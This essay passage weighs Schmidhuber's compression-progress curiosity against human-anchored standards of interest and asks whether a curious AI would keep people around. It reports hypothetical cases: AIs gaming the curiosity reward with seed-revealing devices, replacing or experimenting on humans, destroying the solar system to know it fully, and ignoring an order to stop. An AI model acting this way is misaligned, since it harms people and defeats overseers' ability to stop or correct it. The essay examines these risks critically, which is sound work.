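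r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h).

Here h is everything the machine has observed up to time t + 1, p(t) is the program it used at time t to compress its observations, and C is the length of the compressed result. If the old program needs 1,000,000 bits and the improved one needs 940,000, the reward is 60,000. Both programs have to compress the same history, because otherwise the machine would lose reward whenever a new observation made the history longer.

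Neither formula contains a term for humans. Schmidhuber uses the same principle to explain why mathematicians like short proofs, why he grinned while learning to juggle, and what an artificial scientist should do next. He argues that every intelligent system with goals should try to compress its past experience, because the patterns it finds will help it plan.

That argument shows that curiosity is useful, not that it is worth having for its own sake. Electricity also helps with almost any goal, but few people would call it the purpose of life. Schmidhuber doesn't claim to have proved more than usefulness. He assumes from the start that compression is good and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might be harmful. He also notes that a sufficiently general learning machine could learn whether curiosity was useless in its surroundings.

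### Futures without people

People who would accept AI replacing humanity, sometimes called successionists, often appeal to a value that doesn't depend on humans. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicts that curious AIs will invent their own goals, improve themselves and spread through the galaxy in self-copying robot factories. He expects people to have no significant role in this. He says that is "OK" because human civilisation is an important step, but not the last, on the universe's path towards higher complexity. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he says people should be delighted to be part of the process.

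Schmidhuber doesn't advocate getting rid of people. He expects some AIs to stay fascinated by life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to be more interested in space. He also thinks some people may try to join the AIs by uploading their minds, but that those minds would have to change beyond recognition to keep up.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, holds a less clear-cut view. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is good for intelligence, "ideally" including human intelligence, to spread into the future. He expects people eventually to have less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, but calls himself "very pro-human". In December he said that humanity may be only the start-up program for digital superintelligence, though he still sides with humans, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview. By Musk's account,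 Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" in an argument about the dangers of AI.

These statements value complexity and intelligence, and curiosity is mainly what drives the AIs outwards. Even if compression progress were valuable, Schmidhuber's formula wouldn't justify the change, because it describes the reward one learner gets from its own history. It doesn't imply that a universe with more learners, or cleverer ones, is better. A successionist also needs a principle for adding up the curiosity of different minds, and another for deciding whether a gain for AIs can make up for the loss of people.

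### The case against a human standard

The objection to human anchoring is that a universal value can't depend on the tastes of one species. A model of interestingness depends on human tastes because it learned them from human writing. By this argument, an AI's curiosity is no longer a universal value once such a model has corrected it.

"Depend" is ambiguous here. People discovered prime numbers using human brains, often for human reasons, but 7 would be prime even if nobody had ever counted. Which cheese tastes best, however, depends on who is tasting it. The objection works only if interest is more like the taste of cheese, so that human judgement sets the standard instead of helping people discover one. It also assumes that curiosity didn't depend on any particular observer before the correction.

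### A million digits and three readers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each receive a file of a million decimal digits. Storing the digits one by one takes 3,321,928 bits, or about 3.32 bits per digit. The digits look random, but a 2,000-bit program can print them all. Schmidhuber gives π as an example of a random-looking sequence that a very short program can compute.

Ana studies the file and finds the program. Ben already knew it. Carla never finds it.

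| Reader | Bits needed before | Bits needed after | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3,321,928 | 2,000 | 3,319,928 |
| Ben | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Carla | 3,321,928 | 3,321,928 | 0 |

The file is the same in all three cases, so its interest can't depend on the digits alone. Carla is like the mouse that learns nothing from the designs in Hughes and colleagues' aircraft example. Ben is like the alien expert, and Ana is like the engineering student. Hughes and colleagues also restate their definition in terms of compression, replacing better predictions with shorter descriptions.

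Schmidhuber accepts this dependence. He writes that any objective theory of good art must take the observer into account, and gives the example of Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which people tend to enjoy more if they have learned how it works. Compression progress is therefore universal in the sense that different observers can all seek it, but they will find it in different things.

Observers might still agree if they were good enough at prediction. Hughes and colleagues mention Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. If all reasonable observers come to predict in roughly this way, they should eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

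But no computer can carry out the method in full, and an observer that could would soon be in much the same position as Ben. It would learn to predict the digits almost perfectly and would gain nothing by thinking longer about old data. This is why Schmidhuber defines interest for observers with limited computing power. As observers get closer to the ideal, they agree more but have less left to discover in what they have already seen. Two ideal predictors could also agree on where every fork will be on tomorrow's table but disagree about whether the forks' positions matter.

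Curiosity in its original form depends on the observer, so the objection is wrong on that point, but it still holds that tying curiosity to humans makes it less neutral. Under Schmidhuber's rule, each mind follows its own learning, and no species is favoured. Human anchoring lets the judgement of one species influence what another kind of mind learns.

In OMNI, curiosity remains partly universal because only the filter for boring tasks depends on human taste. An alien could build the same system with an alien judge, and the part that measures learning progress would work the same way.

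### A cheap way to satisfy the formula

Neutrality is worth less if a mind that follows the neutral rule does nothing worth doing. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this could happen. An AI that wanted only simple explanations for its observations could build devices that each turn a short secret number, or seed, into a long, complicated stream of data. Each device would show the AI the stream and then reveal the seed, giving the AI the same kind of discovery that Ana made. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber in person after a talk in 2009.

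A rough calculation shows how well the devices could compete with people for the AI's attention. Schmidhuber estimates that half of a brain's storage could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. Even if an AI could compress one person's entire record to almost nothing, it would save no more bits than by finding the seeds of about 90 million files like Ana's. A device that revealed a thousand seeds a second would supply that many in about 25 hours.

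A person would soon understand how the game works and get bored. The formula doesn't include that kind of boredom, because each new file can't be compressed until its seed appears. A curious machine can therefore avoid static, as in the noisy-TV problem, and still do nothing people would recognise as science.

Schmidhuber expects a more varied future, with many AIs pursuing conflicting goals and competing for resources. An AI that spent its time on seeds might lose to its rivals. But then competition would determine what filled the universe, and the winners might not be especially curious.

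Someone could insist that revealing the seeds of random-number generators is valuable, however hollow it seems to us. Anyone who disagrees already thinks that good curiosity involves more than compression progress. A model of interestingness is an attempt to supply some of what is missing. If a galaxy full of random-number generators would satisfy curiosity defined only as compression progress, making that value less universal may be an improvement.

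### What agreement among people can show

A human judge could still be detecting something that isn't specific to humans, just as a thermometer made in one town can measure temperatures anywhere. The usual evidence is that people agree about what is interesting, but Gangloff distinguishes shared interest from objective interest. Every community in that study was human, so any agreement among them may be specific to humans.

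Agreement among people about what is interesting is only weak evidence that human taste tracks something any mind would value, because people would probably also agree if their taste were merely a product of human biology and schooling. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations equally likely, and that the chance of strong agreement is 90 per cent under the first and 80 per cent under the second. Finding strong agreement would then raise the probability of the first explanation only from 50 to 53 per cent. Not finding it would lower that probability to 33 per cent.

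Agreement with a mind that had a different history would be much better evidence. Language models don't qualify, because they learned from people. Researchers could train a curious agent in a simulated physical world without any human text, then mix its experiments with randomly chosen ones and ask scientists which were interesting. If the scientists preferred the agent's choices, that would suggest that they and the agent share some sense of what is interesting. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people would have designed the simulator, just as they invented the game in which AlphaGo made its discoveries.

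Human interest might also be compression progress as humans experience it. Schmidhuber suggests testing this by giving people sequences of events with hidden patterns and asking how rewarding it feels as their predictions improve. If he is right, the reward should be strongest when the predictions are improving fastest and disappear once they are perfect.

A positive result would connect human taste to a rule that other minds could follow, but it wouldn't make people's judgments universal. People would be reporting what someone with a human memory and education can learn. A judge that copied those reports might recommend a puzzle that an AI could solve instantly, or reject a pattern that the AI could learn but people couldn't. Sheet music can interest a pianist and be meaningless to someone who has never learned to read it, even if their brains work the same way.

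### Why a local standard may be safer

A standard tied to humans may be what people need for safety. A standard that doesn't mention people protects them only as long as they score well on it. If another arrangement of their atoms would produce more complexity, intelligence or compression progress, a system that consistently maximised that value would have a reason to replace them.

Hughes and colleagues, who prioritize human observers for safety, point out that an AI with a much larger memory than ours might keep finding its own discoveries novel and learnable long after people could no longer follow them. The search would still be going well by the AI's standard.

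But a model of human taste doesn't provide the same protection as a living human observer. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a search is open-ended for people only if people keep learning from it. A model of interestingness would keep rating tasks even if no people were left, and a search could get perfect ratings from it by producing what people would have found interesting.

An AI could also be tied too closely to the standard that shaped it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people having moved beyond the incentives of evolution. Reason originally helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People then used it to ask where their desires came from and whether those desires were good, and created cultures and institutions with higher aims than having as many descendants as possible. An AI permanently bound to human interests could not do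 the same and might miss something better.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people approve of how humanity changed using values that the change gave them. An AI that abandoned human values would probably approve of its new ones too, whether it valued justice or making paperclips, and its approval would not reassure anyone left worse off.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the answer may depend on moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true. If moral realism is correct, they think it more likely that a search could produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. That would be a good reason to let agents question the standards they started with.

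Even so, moral realism wouldn't be enough to make such freedom safe. An agent might be able to discover moral truths but never look for them. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it might also know them and not care. People may also be wrong about some objective moral truths, in which case an agent that found the right answers would disagree with us. It would then be hard to tell whether the agent had found a moral truth or was malfunctioning.

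In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worries that giving AI exactly our current values could permanently prevent moral progress. People once accepted slavery, and some came to reject it by noticing that it contradicted their other principles. As a compromise, he suggests an AI that starts from the idea of morality in human literature and works out what that idea would point to if people were wiser and more honest with themselves. He doesn't think developers should begin with this approach, because he thinks they would get it wrong.

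The same approach could apply to interest. A judge could start with human taste but treat it as open to correction, for instance by asking what people would find worthwhile if they understood a neglected subject better. Its conclusions then wouldn't have to match what people currently find interesting. However, it is hard to decide who should check the judge's claims about what better-informed people would think.

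### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Musk's plan relies on the AI being interested in humans, rather than on humans judging what is interesting. In July 2023 he said he wanted xAI's models to be "maximally curious", and predicted that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

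Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might scan everyone and run simulations instead, because they would need fewer resources than a real society. It could also lose interest in happy humans, just as scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to unpleasant experiments.

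Schmidhuber's formula supports this last worry, because the reward comes from improving an explanation and disappears once there is nothing left to improve. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that AIs will be fascinated by life at first, then lose interest once they understand it and turn to other AIs. People keep changing, so they might keep surprising an AI, but it could learn about many of those changes from a small population.

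Musk told Patel that getting rid of humanity would free up enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This version of his argument is better than comparing people with rocks, because it weighs what the AI would lose against what it would gain. Patel objected that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot add little of interest. Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

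The argument also doesn't determine how many people the AI would keep, or how they would live. Musk compares their situation to that of chimpanzees, for which people have set aside protected areas. Chimpanzees are better off in a reserve than without a forest, but they have no say in its boundaries. According to another translated interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk repeated the comparison in October 2026, saying that a curious AI would value human civilisation as a sample of evolution and observe it from a distance.

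*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that cared about truth above all else would have better uses for its resources than keeping people happy, healthy and free, because such people are not an especially efficient means of producing truths. This argument is strongest for an AI that cares about nothing else. If the AI also had even a modest concern for people, keeping them might take very little of the resources available in space, but that concern, rather than curiosity, would then be protecting them.

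Musk's plan and human anchoring both connect human interest with safety, but people have opposite roles in them. Under Musk's plan, people are the objects of interest, like fruit flies studied by a geneticist who decides which results are interesting. In OMNI, human writing provides the standard for judging which tasks are interesting for an agent. An observer who finds people interesting has a reason to keep looking at them, but supplying the standard gives people some influence over what the observer does next.

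That influence can fail too. Alexander imagines an AI that researchers reward for curious behaviour, such as exploring lost cities. It might learn the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting people would find it. It would behave well during training, but once it was powerful enough, it might destroy everything in the solar system, including the people whose taste was part of its goal, because an empty solar system is easy to know completely.

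According to Huxiu, by December 2026 Musk was suggesting another goal for AI, maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal mentions people directly, so it doesn't rely on their being interesting. But by Musk's earlier reasoning it has a drawback, because someone has to decide what counts as freedom and how to weigh one person's freedom against another's.

Alexander would rather start with AI that follows human instructions. People could then tell it to be as curious as possible, watch what happens, and tell it to stop. An AI whose only goal is curiosity may ignore the order to stop, because obeying it may not serve that goal.
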